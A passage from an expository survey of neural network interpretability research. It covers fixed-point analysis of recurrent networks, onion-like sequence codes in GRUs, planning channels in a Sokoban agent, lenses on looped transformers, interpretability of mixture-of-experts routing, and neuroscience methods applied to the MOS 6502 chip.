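If the state is −0.96 and a plural subject arrives, the state jumps to 0.80, then rises to 0.92 and 0.95 as it approaches 0.96. A weaker input of 1 moves the state only to −0.72, and it then falls back to −0.96. In "The apples in the box", the plural signal does not fade over the last three words, whereas it would fade with the linear state in the earlier example.

A network with a thousand units is impossible to plot like this, so Sussillo and Barak search for its fixed points numerically. They minimize

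$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(h) \rVert^2$$

where $F(h)$ is the rate at which the state changes (for the step-by-step network above, $f(h) - h$). Starting the search from many states that the network visits while working finds stable fixed points. It also finds saddles, which attract the state from most directions and repel it in a few, and slow points, where the state barely moves. The matrix of slopes at each point then shows which disturbances shrink and which grow.

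They tested this on a 1,000-unit network trained to remember the sign of the last pulse on each of three inputs. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three signs, and most of the rest were saddles with one unstable direction. To check that the network uses the saddles to switch memories, they gradually increased the strength of a pulse. As the pulse got stronger, the network's state passed closer to a saddle and eventually crossed over to the new memory.

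This method requires the network to apply the same update repeatedly, which an ordinary transformer doesn't do because each layer has its own weights. The input also has to stay constant. In another of their networks, which produced waves at 51 frequencies, each constant input had its own fixed point. A language model receives a new token at every step, so its fixed points would change with each token.

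### Storing a sequence by magnitude

Most current methods assume that features are directions. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found small networks that break this assumption. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them. Leaving out how it computes its proposed new content $u_t$, a GRU's update is

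$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t$$

where the gate $z_t$ sets, for each entry of the state, how much of the new content enters. GRUs with states of 48 to 1,024 numbers all learned the task, with at least 95% of sequences exactly right.

The researchers first looked for a separate set of directions for each position in the sequence. They learned a rotation of the state, swapped the part for one position between two sequences, and checked whether the network then repeated the sequence with that token changed. This worked for large networks. In medium-sized ones, the directions stood for pairs of neighbouring tokens instead. Neither approach worked for the smallest networks.

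The gates provided the clue. In a large network, different entries closed sharply at different times, so each position got its own part of the state. In a small one, all the gates closed gradually together, so each token entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. The researchers therefore tried replacing a token by adding a scaled difference:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$$

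The vectors $e$ are learned for each token, and the scale $s_j$ depends only on the position $j$. The table gives the share of successful interventions.

| What the intervention assumes | 64 numbers | 128 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each position | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Separate directions for each pair of neighbours | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| One direction per token, with scale marking position | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

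Csordás and colleagues also built a toy version, in which each token's scale is 0.4 times that of the token before. Suppose token A is (1, 0) and token B is (0, 1), and the network stores three tokens at scales 1, 0.4 and 0.16. The sequence A B A becomes (1.16, 0.4). The first entry is larger, so the network outputs A. Subtracting A at scale 1 leaves (0.16, 0.4), so the next output is B. Subtracting B at scale 0.4 leaves (0.16, 0), so the last output is A. The researchers call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off each token to reach the next.

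Linear probes fail on such a code. The two numbers in the example always add up to 1.56, so the first one identifies the whole sequence:

| Sequence | BBB | BBA | BAB | BAA | ABB | ABA | AAB | AAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 0 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.40 | 1.56 |

A linear probe can read the first token by testing whether the number is above 0.78. But the third token alternates along the row, and a linear probe can split the row at only one point, so it gets that token right in at most five of the eight sequences. In the real GRUs with 64 numbers, a linear probe recovered 1% of sequences, a standard nonlinear probe recovered 4%, and a probe that removed one token at a time recovered 97%.

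A sparse autoencoder could mislead researchers more subtly. With A and B as its dictionary, it would reconstruct (1.16, 0.4) perfectly and correctly show that both tokens are present. But their order would be encoded in the exact strengths of the two features, which researchers usually read as how strongly each feature is present.

The GRUs probably use this code to save space. A separate direction for each of 30 tokens in each of nine positions would require 270 distinguishable directions, while the onion code needs only 30. Peeling also depends on feeding each output back into the network. Without this feedback, even GRUs with 64 hidden units learned linear codes, and a linear probe recovered 89% of sequences.

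This disproves the claim that networks represent everything as directions, but it's weak evidence about large language models. The code suits reading a list in order, whereas a language model may need any earlier word at any time. Csordás and colleagues suggest that similar codes might still arise in language models, which also have to fit a great many features into a relatively small residual stream, but they didn't test this. Their table also gives reason to interpret interventions cautiously, since editing by scale worked in the largest GRUs even though those networks had separate directions for each position.

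### A network that plans

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto targets. The player can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. DRC, the agent researchers have studied most closely, learned the game by trial and error and has no built-in model of its rules. It has three recurrent convolutional layers, which it runs three times before each move. Each layer's state consists of channels, which are grids that match the board square by square.

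In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) guessed that the agent would represent, for each square, the direction it will next push a box off that square. They trained linear probes on the 32 numbers at each square of a layer. These did far better than probes trained on the board itself, and the decoded directions often formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves, the decoded plan kept improving, so probing only a single early activation would have revealed a less accurate plan.

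Researchers tested whether the agent uses these plans by adding the probes' directions to its state in 200 levels where it could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route. The agent then took the long route in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28–34% for random directions. Changing a box's route worked less often, in 56–81% of cases.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on difficult standard levels. Probes predicted the agent's own future moves fairly well, with an F1 score (which balances false alarms against misses) of 72%. But using those probes to redirect the agent succeeded only 21% of the time, even when any alternative direction counted as a success. For box moves, the corresponding figures were 86% and 83%. The results for the agent's own moves show that a probe can predict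 behaviour well from information that has little influence on it.

The box probe also worked on a ResNet, which plays the game without recurrence, scoring 84.5%. The recurrent agent's plan improved over time, while the ResNet computed its plan from scratch at every move and improved it from layer to layer.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then found that the probes were unnecessary because individual channels already hold the plan. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means a box there will go right. Editing box channels redirected the agent 86% of the time, slightly more often than using the probe did, and editing agent channels worked 53% of the time. The probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

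Sparse autoencoders did not help either. In the 2024 study, every interpretable feature they produced already existed as a single channel, and their features for the agent's next move scored 5.9 percentage points lower on average than the channels did. This is probably because the network's gates act on each entry of the state separately, which gives the state a privileged basis and leaves less reason to search for other directions.

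Once the researchers had located the plan, they could read the algorithm from the weights. The network marks initial moves next to boxes and targets. Its recurrent weights then extend these marks one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. Where two routes compete, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers removed the weights that connect the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

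The agent compares alternative plans through competition between channels, which the later study found by examining these weights and following activations over time. The 2024 study had tentatively concluded that the agent doesn't compare plans, because it couldn't find a value for each plan with probes.

The explanation is incomplete, with 21 of the 96 channels still unlabelled, but it passed several tests. Erasing the stored values of the 59 channels that hold routes lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The researchers found the same mechanisms in four more networks trained from other seeds. When they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. Sokoban is an unusually convenient case, though, because each part of the network's state corresponds to a square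 on the board, and a language model's state has no such map.

### Transformers that repeat their layers

Looped transformers run the same layers several times before predicting a token. This adds computation without adding parameters, and some developers hope it will let models reason in hidden vectors instead of written text. Because the prompt stays the same while the layers repeat, these models also meet the main condition for fixed-point analysis.

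Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, has two opening layers, four core layers that it repeats, and two closing layers. With 16 repetitions, a token passes through 68 layers. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) read Huginn's activations with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which sends an activation through the two closing layers before scoring tokens.

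The two lenses often gave contradictory results. On arithmetic questions, the logit lens decoded the output of the fourth core layer as words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens decoded the same vector as digits. At the first core layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer". A researcher who used only the logit lens, and only at the end of each repetition, might conclude that Huginn doesn't represent numbers.

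Lu and colleagues then used each lens where it worked best to look for hidden reasoning steps. For 2 × 3 + 1, a model that reasons step by step should represent 6 before 7. Across 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly, the final answer and the intermediate result rose in the rankings together, with the final answer ahead at first. Around the sixth repetition the order usually reversed, which might mean the model was rechecking its answer. The researchers found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning but didn't rule it out. Huginn is a weak test case, since it got only 19% of these simple questions right.

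The Jacobian lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, measures how a small change in an activation $h_v$ affects a later activation $h_t$, and averages this over many texts:

$$J_v = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}\right], \qquad \text{logits} = \mathrm{unembed}(J_v h_v)$$

The average is useful only if the effect is similar across texts. If later layers multiply a signal by 1 on half the texts and by −1 on the other half, the average is zero, so the lens shows nothing even though the signal gets through every time.

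In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) applied this lens to Huginn and to Ouro, which runs a stack of 48 layers four times. They first had to fix the software, because a standard recorder silently keeps only the activation from the last repetition. They then treated each repetition of a layer as a separate layer, so the usual fitting procedure could run unchanged.

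The lens failed on both models when its target was the model's final activation. For Ouro, it returned punctuation throughout the first three loops. When Wang and Reid fitted a separate lens for the end of each loop, meaningful content appeared from the second loop onwards. One prompt asked for the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". Both the second and third loops represented "Italy", but a linear map from one to the other did not preserve it.

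Ouro's training explains why. The model was trained to predict the next token at the end of every loop, so each loop converts its results into a form close to output tokens, and the next loop converts them back. Huginn had no such training, and its lenses worked over a distance of about two repetitions. Lenses fitted at the same distance from their targets in different repetitions were almost identical (cosine similarity 0.9991), so a lens from one repetition can be reused in the others.

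Interventions also worked, but they had to follow the same boundaries. In Ouro, an edit has to continue through every remaining loop, because each loop tends to rebuild the original content. In Huginn, edits have an effect only within about the last two repetitions. In 97 attempts, Huginn never named a concept that the researchers had inserted, while Ouro could. Wang and Reid link this difference to Ouro's training at the end of each loop, but the two models also differ in other ways.

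Researchers also use linear probes on looped models, for example in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026). Anyone who trains a probe or a sparse autoencoder on such a model has to decide whether to pool activations from all the loops. The lens results suggest that pooling would be safer in Huginn than in Ouro, where a direction that represents "Italy" in one loop may represent something else in the next.

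## Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router sends each token to a few of many experts. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, write the usual version as

$$g_i(x) = \frac{e^{(W_r x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{(W_r x)_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

The router's matrix $W_r$ gives every expert a score, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of the $k$ experts with the highest scores. The layer adds their outputs $E_i(x)$, weighted by $g_i(x)$. Some models first rescale these weights to sum to one over the selected experts.

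The weights change smoothly with the input, but the set of chosen experts changes in jumps. Suppose a layer runs one expert per token, with a weight of 1. For the token "box", expert 3 scores 2.0 and expert 17 scores 1.9. Expert 3 raises the model's preference for "are" over "is" by 3, while expert 17 would lower it by 1. An edit in an earlier layer that lowers expert 3's score by 0.05 changes nothing, but one that lowers it by 0.15 makes the layer run expert 17 instead, and the layer's contribution drops from 3 to −1. A gradient computed at the original activation can't predict this drop, because very small changes in the scores have no effect.

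### Interventions that change the routing

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which runs 8 of 256 experts per layer, and Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which runs 8 of 128. They replaced active experts with inactive ones in up to three layers and measured the change in the gap between the model's scores for two answers to a multiple-choice question. They also predicted each change from gradients and second derivatives computed at five points between the original and edited runs.

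On 24 questions, the average prediction error was 0.0553 for Qwen and 0.1215 for Gemma. When Xu and colleagues forced later layers to keep their original experts, the errors fell to 0.0002 and 0.0014. The effects kept over 90% of their average size, so almost all the error came from later layers switching experts. Computing the derivatives at twenty points instead of five barely reduced the error.

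Their own method also records what the unselected experts would have produced, and uses this to estimate the effect of later switches. It reduced the error by 60–63% on Qwen's three sets of questions and by 22–47% on Gemma's. But it currently takes more computation than running the edited model, which gives the exact effect. For now, researchers who study a few interventions on a mixture-of-experts model would do better to run them than estimate them.

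Even an exact measurement of an expert's effect depends on how the expert is removed. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) suppresses an expert's contribution without changing the layer's routing. The alternative is to set the expert's score to minus infinity, so that the next-ranked expert takes its place. In the example above, suppressing expert 3 lowers the preference for "are" by 3, which is the expert's own contribution. Excluding it from the ranking lowers the preference by 4, which also includes the effect of the expert that replaces it.

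Interventions elsewhere in the network can change the routing too. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that suppressing one attention head in a Qwen model cut the average routing probability of the top four experts by 54%.

### Imitating a layer of experts

A transcoder for a mixture-of-experts layer has to imitate hundreds of MLPs and the router's choice among them, rather than the single MLP of a dense layer. If one of its features copies a neuron in expert 3, that feature should be zero whenever the router doesn't select expert 3, even if the token would strongly activate the neuron. The selection depends on the scores of all the other experts, and a transcoder feature can't fully capture this with a single direction and a threshold.

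Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder on one mixture-of-experts layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 131,584 neurons, and checked how many of those neurons had a closely matching feature. A typical transcoder for a model of this size has 262,144 features, or about two per neuron, one for each sign of the neuron's activation. Only 25.6% of the neurons had a close match, or 44.0% when the transcoder's features were initialized from the neurons' own weights. In a dense layer of Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder with about three features per neuron matched 78%. Routing may not be the only reason for the difference, since even a dense MLP trained to imitate another of the same design and width did not learn all of the original's neurons.

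Neurons are a more attractive alternative in mixture-of-experts models than in dense models. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons in dense models almost never detect specific two-word phrases. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has far more neurons to choose from, the best neuron responded most strongly to the right phrase 20.1% of the time.

They also built attribution graphs from this model's neurons for 23 short prompts. Among the routed experts, which the router chooses between, one or two usually had most of the group's influence on the output in a given layer. But each layer also has a shared expert, which runs on every token, and in most layers it had more influence than all the routed experts together. In the last few layers, pruning removed every neuron outside the shared expert. Shabalin and Piotrowski aren't sure whether the routed experts really matter so little there or whether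 the graphs underestimate their influence.

Sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream avoid the problem because they only have to describe the activations, not the experts that produced them. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) released autoencoders for every layer of two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, along with five dense models. These autoencoders can show which features are present after a layer, but not which expert produced them.

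### Superposition in toy experts

Superposition lets a dense network store many rare features in few dimensions. A mixture-of-experts model can also exploit rarity by running a feature's parameters only when the feature appears. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested whether this reduces superposition. They extended a toy model that Elhage and colleagues used for dense networks in 2022.

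Each input $x$ is a list of independent features, most of them zero. A router picks the experts, and each chosen expert $e$ compresses the list into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct it:

$$h^e = W^e x, \qquad \hat x^e = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((W^e)^\top h^e + b^e\big)$$

Training minimizes the squared error, with more weight on features marked as important. Chaudhari and colleagues measured superposition by the number of features per dimension. For a dense model with $m$ dimensions, this is

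$$\frac{\lVert W \rVert_F^2}{m}$$

which adds up the squared lengths of the feature directions and divides by the number of dimensions. The earlier toy network, with "plural", "container" and "French" in two dimensions, scores 3/2 = 1.5. Anything above 1 means superposition. For a model with experts, they averaged this over the experts according to how often the router used each one.

In the main comparison, every model had 100 features and 20 dimensions in total. The dense model had all 20 dimensions in one block, while the others divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense model had the most features per dimension, and this ratio fell as the number of experts rose.

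Interference is lower because the router separates features, so a feature can interfere only with others in the same expert. In the dense toy network, French text would partly activate the direction for "plural". If "French" and "plural" belong to different experts, French text sent to the first expert never reaches that direction.

Some of the reduction in superposition came from representing fewer features. The dense model stored more features and had a lower reconstruction error than any of the models with experts, although the gap shrank as experts were added.

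Chaudhari and colleagues also looked for the phase changes seen in dense toy models, where making a feature slightly rarer or more important can abruptly change how the model represents it. A feature that the model ignored may get its own dimension, or one with its own dimension may start to overlap with others. In models with two or three experts, most of these abrupt changes became gradual. Theories that predict superposition from the rarity and importance of features may therefore need changes before they apply to mixture-of-experts models. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that the fraction of experts active at once is a better guide.

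The models were very small. The phase-change experiments used two or three features, with one active expert of one or two dimensions, and none of the models had attention or predicted text. In this study, "monosemantic" means only that features don't overlap, so a monosemantic feature need not have its own neuron.

### Neurons inside real experts

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) looked for the same trend in 12 language models. It tested how well probes limited to a few neurons could detect 58 concepts, including parts of speech and types of LaTeX and code. Single-neuron probes often scored almost perfectly on experts but did much worse on dense models. OLMoE-1B-7B beat OLMo-7B, a dense model that uses seven times as many parameters per token. Among the mixture-of-experts models, those that activated a smaller fraction of their experts tended to do better.

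Two features of the method favour the experts. Herbst and colleagues tried every expert in every layer and kept the best result for each concept. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers of 128 experts, which gives 6,144 candidates, whereas a dense model has one per layer. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it, which can undo their earlier balancing of the examples. If 90% of an expert's test tokens are LaTeX, a probe that always predicts "LaTeX" gets an F1 score of 0.95 without using any neuron. The results are consistent with the toy models, but the size of the experts' advantage is uncertain.

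Herbst and colleagues then had a language model label whole experts from the passages where each expert's output was largest. Most of the labels scored above 0.8, and the researchers concluded that experts are narrow specialists in tasks such as closing brackets in LaTeX.

### What the router responds to

Lasy and colleagues studied the router's decisions and came to a different conclusion. They compared the hypothesis that each expert covers one coherent domain, such as medicine, with what they call superposed specialisation, in which each expert covers a collection of unrelated narrow topics.

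One study applied sparse autoencoders to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which runs 4 of 32 experts per layer, and OLMoE-1B-7B, which runs 8 of 64. On gpt-oss-20b, the autoencoder's features predicted the router's choice of experts with a macro-F1 (an F1 score averaged over categories) of 0.73, much better than predictions from the tokens alone.

To test the hypotheses, they took the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection, had a language model describe each feature, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had one topic, all 20 features should fall into one cluster. If the features were random, the expected number of clusters would be

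$$50\left[1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right] \approx 16.6$$

The average was 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, each measured in one late layer. An expert's features are therefore more related than a random selection but far from a single topic. The prediction of a single cluster is rather strict, since the features of an expert specialized in medicine might fall into separate clusters for anatomy, diseases and procedures. However, one expert responded both to preprocessor directives in C and to herbs and spices, which hardly belong to one subject.

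Their method, RouterInterp, uses such features to describe the expert. For each feature, it gives a language model passages where the feature is active and the router chose the expert, and others where the feature is active but the router didn't choose the expert. The model then writes one description covering all the features. A second language model uses the description to judge whether the router chose the expert in new passages, which it did in 15% of them.

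| Basis for the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Tokens most often sent to the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Description from passages with the largest expert output (Herbst and colleagues' method) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The token statistics barely improve on always answering "yes". RouterInterp does clearly better, though its descriptions still miss much of what determines the routing. The features seem to account for the improvement, because a language model given ordinary passages routed to the expert scored only 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b. The method depends on the quality of the autoencoder. In layer 16 of gpt-oss-20b, where reconstruction was worst, a probe on neurons predicted the routing better than one on features.

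The labels from Herbst and colleagues' method scored so much lower here partly because this test was harder than theirs. Their test had equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so always answering "yes" would score 0.67. Its positive examples also came from the passages where the expert's output was largest, so a label that described only the expert's main use could still do well.

### Clean neurons in mixed experts

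The findings about neurons and about routing are compatible. An expert in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 512 neurons. One neuron could respond only to preprocessor directives and another only to spices, so each would have a single meaning even though the expert as a whole would not.

Lasy and colleagues argue that separation inside experts even encourages this mixture. Features interfere only when they are active together in the same expert. Preprocessor directives and spices rarely appear in the same text, so they can share an expert with little interference, whereas anatomy and diseases often appear together and would compete for the same dimensions if they shared one. This is plausible, but they haven't shown that it is why routers behave this way.

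They also suggest that training encourages mixed experts by penalizing uneven use of the experts. If a batch of training text covers only a few topics, the router has to spread each topic over many experts. This effect seems less likely for OLMoE, whose batches contain about four million tokens.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, provide more direct evidence that specialization can exist within mixed experts. In six models, they ranked neurons by how much they contributed to a layer's output on text from a given domain, such as medicine or code, and took the top 6.25%. The top neurons for two samples from the same domain overlapped by 58–74%, compared with 15–24% for samples from different domains and about 6% expected by chance.

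Some of this agreement could arise because the router sends medical text to the same experts each time. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated the overlap expected from choosing neurons at random while keeping the number from each expert fixed. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher, so the samples agreed on particular neurons within experts. Experts with an unusually large share of a domain's neurons also tended to receive more of that domain's tokens, though they also served other domains.

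The ranking of neurons kept changing during pretraining, even when the ranking of experts looked stable. During post-training, when developers turn a base model into an assistant, the neuron ranking barely changed from one checkpoint to the next. A list of important neurons may therefore remain useful through post-training.

If individual experts serve several topics, removing the ones associated with one topic should also harm performance on others. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested this in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* on Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters. Before running any ablations, they chose six groups of 16 experts, one group each that the router favoured for mathematics, code, general questions, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. They then prevented the router from selecting each group. To count as a module, a group had to have a larger effect when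 removed than 16 random experts, and its largest side effect could be at most a third of the intended effect.

Only the Arabic group clearly passed. Excluding it raised the model's perplexity on Arabic from 8.2 to 49, with much smaller effects on other languages. The Spanish group passed on one collection of texts, but on another, excluding it affected Arabic almost exactly a third as much as Spanish. The mathematics group looked selective when Salomone and colleagues measured the likelihood of correct solutions. When they measured accuracy instead, excluding the group lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics and 11 on general questions, although these tests had only 25 and 80 questions.

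Lasy and colleagues cite work in which disabling a small set of experts reliably switched a model's refusals on or off. This result shows that the experts take part in refusing, but calling them "refusal experts" would also require checking what else the model loses without them.

### Models designed to be readable

Some researchers change the architecture to suit interpretability methods. MoE-X (2025) uses wide experts with ReLU and a router that favours sparse activations, so that individual neurons have fewer meanings. Monet (2025) uses so many experts that each can be narrow, and its developers edit what the model can do by switching experts on or off. Lasy and colleagues agree that routing becomes easier to interpret with very many experts, but note that this can require more experts than is efficient to train.

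Mixture of Wide Experts instead restricts where each expert can write. In a standard layer, every chosen expert writes to the whole residual stream. If one expert adds (1, 0.5) and another adds (0.2, −0.5), the sum is (1.2, 0), and the second number no longer shows that either expert wrote to it. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, give each expert its own part $S_e$ of the output:

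$$y_{S_e} = \begin{cases} \alpha_e(x)\,u_e(x) & \text{if the router chooses expert } e\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha_e$ is the routing weight and $u_e$ is the expert's output. In their language models, each layer has 768 experts and runs 38 of them per token. Every expert reads all 768 numbers in the residual stream, passes them through eight neurons, and writes to just one position.

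They trained this design alongside a dense model and a standard mixture-of-experts model, each on 10 billion tokens and with similar computation per token. To measure readability, they had a language model describe each output position from passages where its value was large. The score reflects how much better this description fitted new passages than a description of another position did.

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Readability of output positions | Readability of autoencoder features |
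|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.375 | 0.489 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 2.22 | 0.268 | not reported |
| Mixture of Wide Experts | 2.417 | 0.523 | 0.556 |

The standard mixture-of-experts model had the least readable outputs. This seems to contradict Herbst and colleagues, but they studied the neurons inside each expert, whereas this test concerns positions in the output, where contributions from 38 experts overlap. A researcher who examined only the combined output would miss any clarity in the separate experts.

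The new design's output positions required no extra training and were slightly more readable than the features of an autoencoder trained on the dense model. Mankash and colleagues could also use these positions directly to change the model's output. The model normally continues "A rectangle has four" with "sides", but it predicted "degrees" when they added the values of seven positions recorded on "A right angle is 90". In another test, they used 15 positions to detect hazardous requests and added a stored pattern to seven positions to trigger a refusal. The next token then began a refusal for 99 of 100 hazardous requests and 9 of 100 harmless ones. The corresponding procedure in the dense model triggered refusals for only two hazardous requests.

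The separation holds only within one layer's update, since attention and later layers can mix the positions again. The readability scores also come from one trained model per design, and the largest has fewer than 400 million parameters. The main obstacle to adoption is probably the new design's loss, which was slightly lower than the dense model's but much higher than that of the standard mixture of experts, the design it would have to replace.

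## Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor, and systems that are not neural networks

Interpretability methods are hard to check on trained networks because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Engineers know how a microprocessor works because they designed it, so Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to one in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* The methods produced many results that looked like those from real brains, but they did not explain how the chip works.

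### The chip and its behaviours

Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another group had removed the casing of several chips with hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and worked out how the 3,510 transistors (electrically controlled switches) are connected. The wiring diagram was accurate enough for a simulation that runs real video games. In this simulation, Jonas and Kording could record or change any transistor at any moment.

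The games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall served as the chip's three behaviours. Each game started up and ran for ten seconds of game time. Nobody played them, because the simulator was too slow and had no working controls.

The correct explanation of the chip has several levels. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the decoder activates an arithmetic unit, which adds the contents of two registers (storage slots that hold one byte each). The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether any of the methods would lead towards this description.

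### Wiring and lesions

Neuroscientists hope to learn a lot from the connectome, the complete map of a brain's connections. Jonas and Kording already had a map of the chip's connections, so they ran an algorithm that groups transistors by what they connect to and at what distance. On the part of the chip that holds three registers, it found sensible groups, including one that stores values from one clock tick to the next and another that controls how the registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. But all the transistors are physically of one type, and the groups don't reveal what the chip computes with them.

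The lesion study damaged one transistor at a time by forcing its input high, which leaves it permanently on. It then tested whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

The second row appears to contain "Donkey Kong transistors" and "Space Invaders transistors". Jonas and Kording call this interpretation grossly misleading, because the transistors implement simple operations that any program can use.

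An invented example shows how a transistor can look specific to one game. Suppose the damaged transistor is in an adder, and the damage forces the eights digit of every binary sum to 1. While starting up, Space Invaders and Pitfall add 5 and 4. The answer, 9, is 1001 in binary, which already has a 1 in the eights place, so the damage changes nothing. Donkey Kong adds 3 and 2, and the adder returns 13 (1101) instead of 5 (0101). If the game uses this number to find its next instruction, it crashes. A researcher who saw only which games crashed could conclude that the transistor is specific to Donkey Kong, although it helps add numbers for every program.

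The label also depends on which other games are in the study. If a fourth game added 3 and 2, it would crash too, and the transistor would no longer look specific to Donkey Kong. Including more games can shorten the list of Donkey Kong transistors but not lengthen it.

### Tuning curves, correlations and rhythms

A tuning curve shows how a neuron's firing rate depends on some property of the world, such as the brightness of a light. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted every transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel that Space Invaders had just displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. Jonas and Kording show five examples, none of which is directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness.

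They suspect that the tuning reflects different stages of the game. For example, a game might run a counting loop while it clears the screen to black. Transistors in the counting circuit would then be most active when the pixels are dark, so they would seem to detect darkness.

Next, they recorded which of 64 transistors switched on at the same time. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, which suggests that the transistors act independently, but a model that assumed independence failed badly at predicting how many would switch on together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in real neurons. It needs no elaborate explanation, because weak correlations add up. If $n$ transistors each switch on with probability $p$, and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the number $N$ that switch on together has variance

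$$\mathrm{Var}(N) = n\,p(1-p)\,\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big]$$

With 64 transistors and a correlation of only 0.02, the term in brackets is 2.26, so the variance is more than twice what it would be if the transistors were independent. Many different mechanisms could produce the same group statistics.

Electrodes in the brain often pick up the combined activity of many nearby neurons, called the local field potential. The equivalent for the chip was the average switching activity around a point on its surface. Different regions had different rhythms, and power fell with frequency roughly as it does in brain recordings. Some neuroscientists interpret this pattern as a sign that the brain organizes itself near a critical point between order and disorder, but that explanation is implausible for a processor. The chip's rhythms are by-products of its computation. For example, a loop that repeats every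 20 steps creates a 20-step rhythm in the circuits it uses, regardless of what the loop does.

### Granger causality and dimensionality reduction

Granger causality tests whether the past of one signal helps predict another. One model predicts signal $Y$ from its own past, and a second model also uses the past of signal $X$. If their errors have variances $\sigma^2_{Y}$ and $\sigma^2_{Y,X}$, the strength of the influence is

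$$G_{X \to Y} = \ln\frac{\sigma^2_{Y}}{\sigma^2_{Y,X}}$$

$G$ is 0 if adding $X$ doesn't reduce the error variance, and 0.69 if adding $X$ halves it. Jonas and Kording used a version that also accounts for the other regions they recorded.

The resulting map of the chip correctly showed that the decoder influences the status bits, which record facts about recent results, and that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But during Donkey Kong it showed communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and during Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Prediction is an unreliable guide to causes because one region's activity can predict another's even if nothing passes between them, for example when a clock signal reaches the first region slightly earlier.

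The last method used all 3,510 transistors at once. Non-negative matrix factorization approximates a table of activity $X$, with a row for each time step and a column for each transistor, as

$$X \approx WH$$

$H$ contains a few patterns of transistor activity, and $W$ gives the strength of each pattern at each time step. Neither matrix can have negative entries. Jonas and Kording used six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results. They then compared each pattern's strength over time with 25 signals of known purpose. One pattern closely followed the processor's clock, and another followed the signal for switching between reading and writing memory.

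The chip does use both signals, but knowing this doesn't explain how it adds two numbers. Comparing six patterns with 25 signals gives 150 correlations, so a few good matches are less impressive than they look, and Jonas and Kording chose particularly interpretable ones to show.

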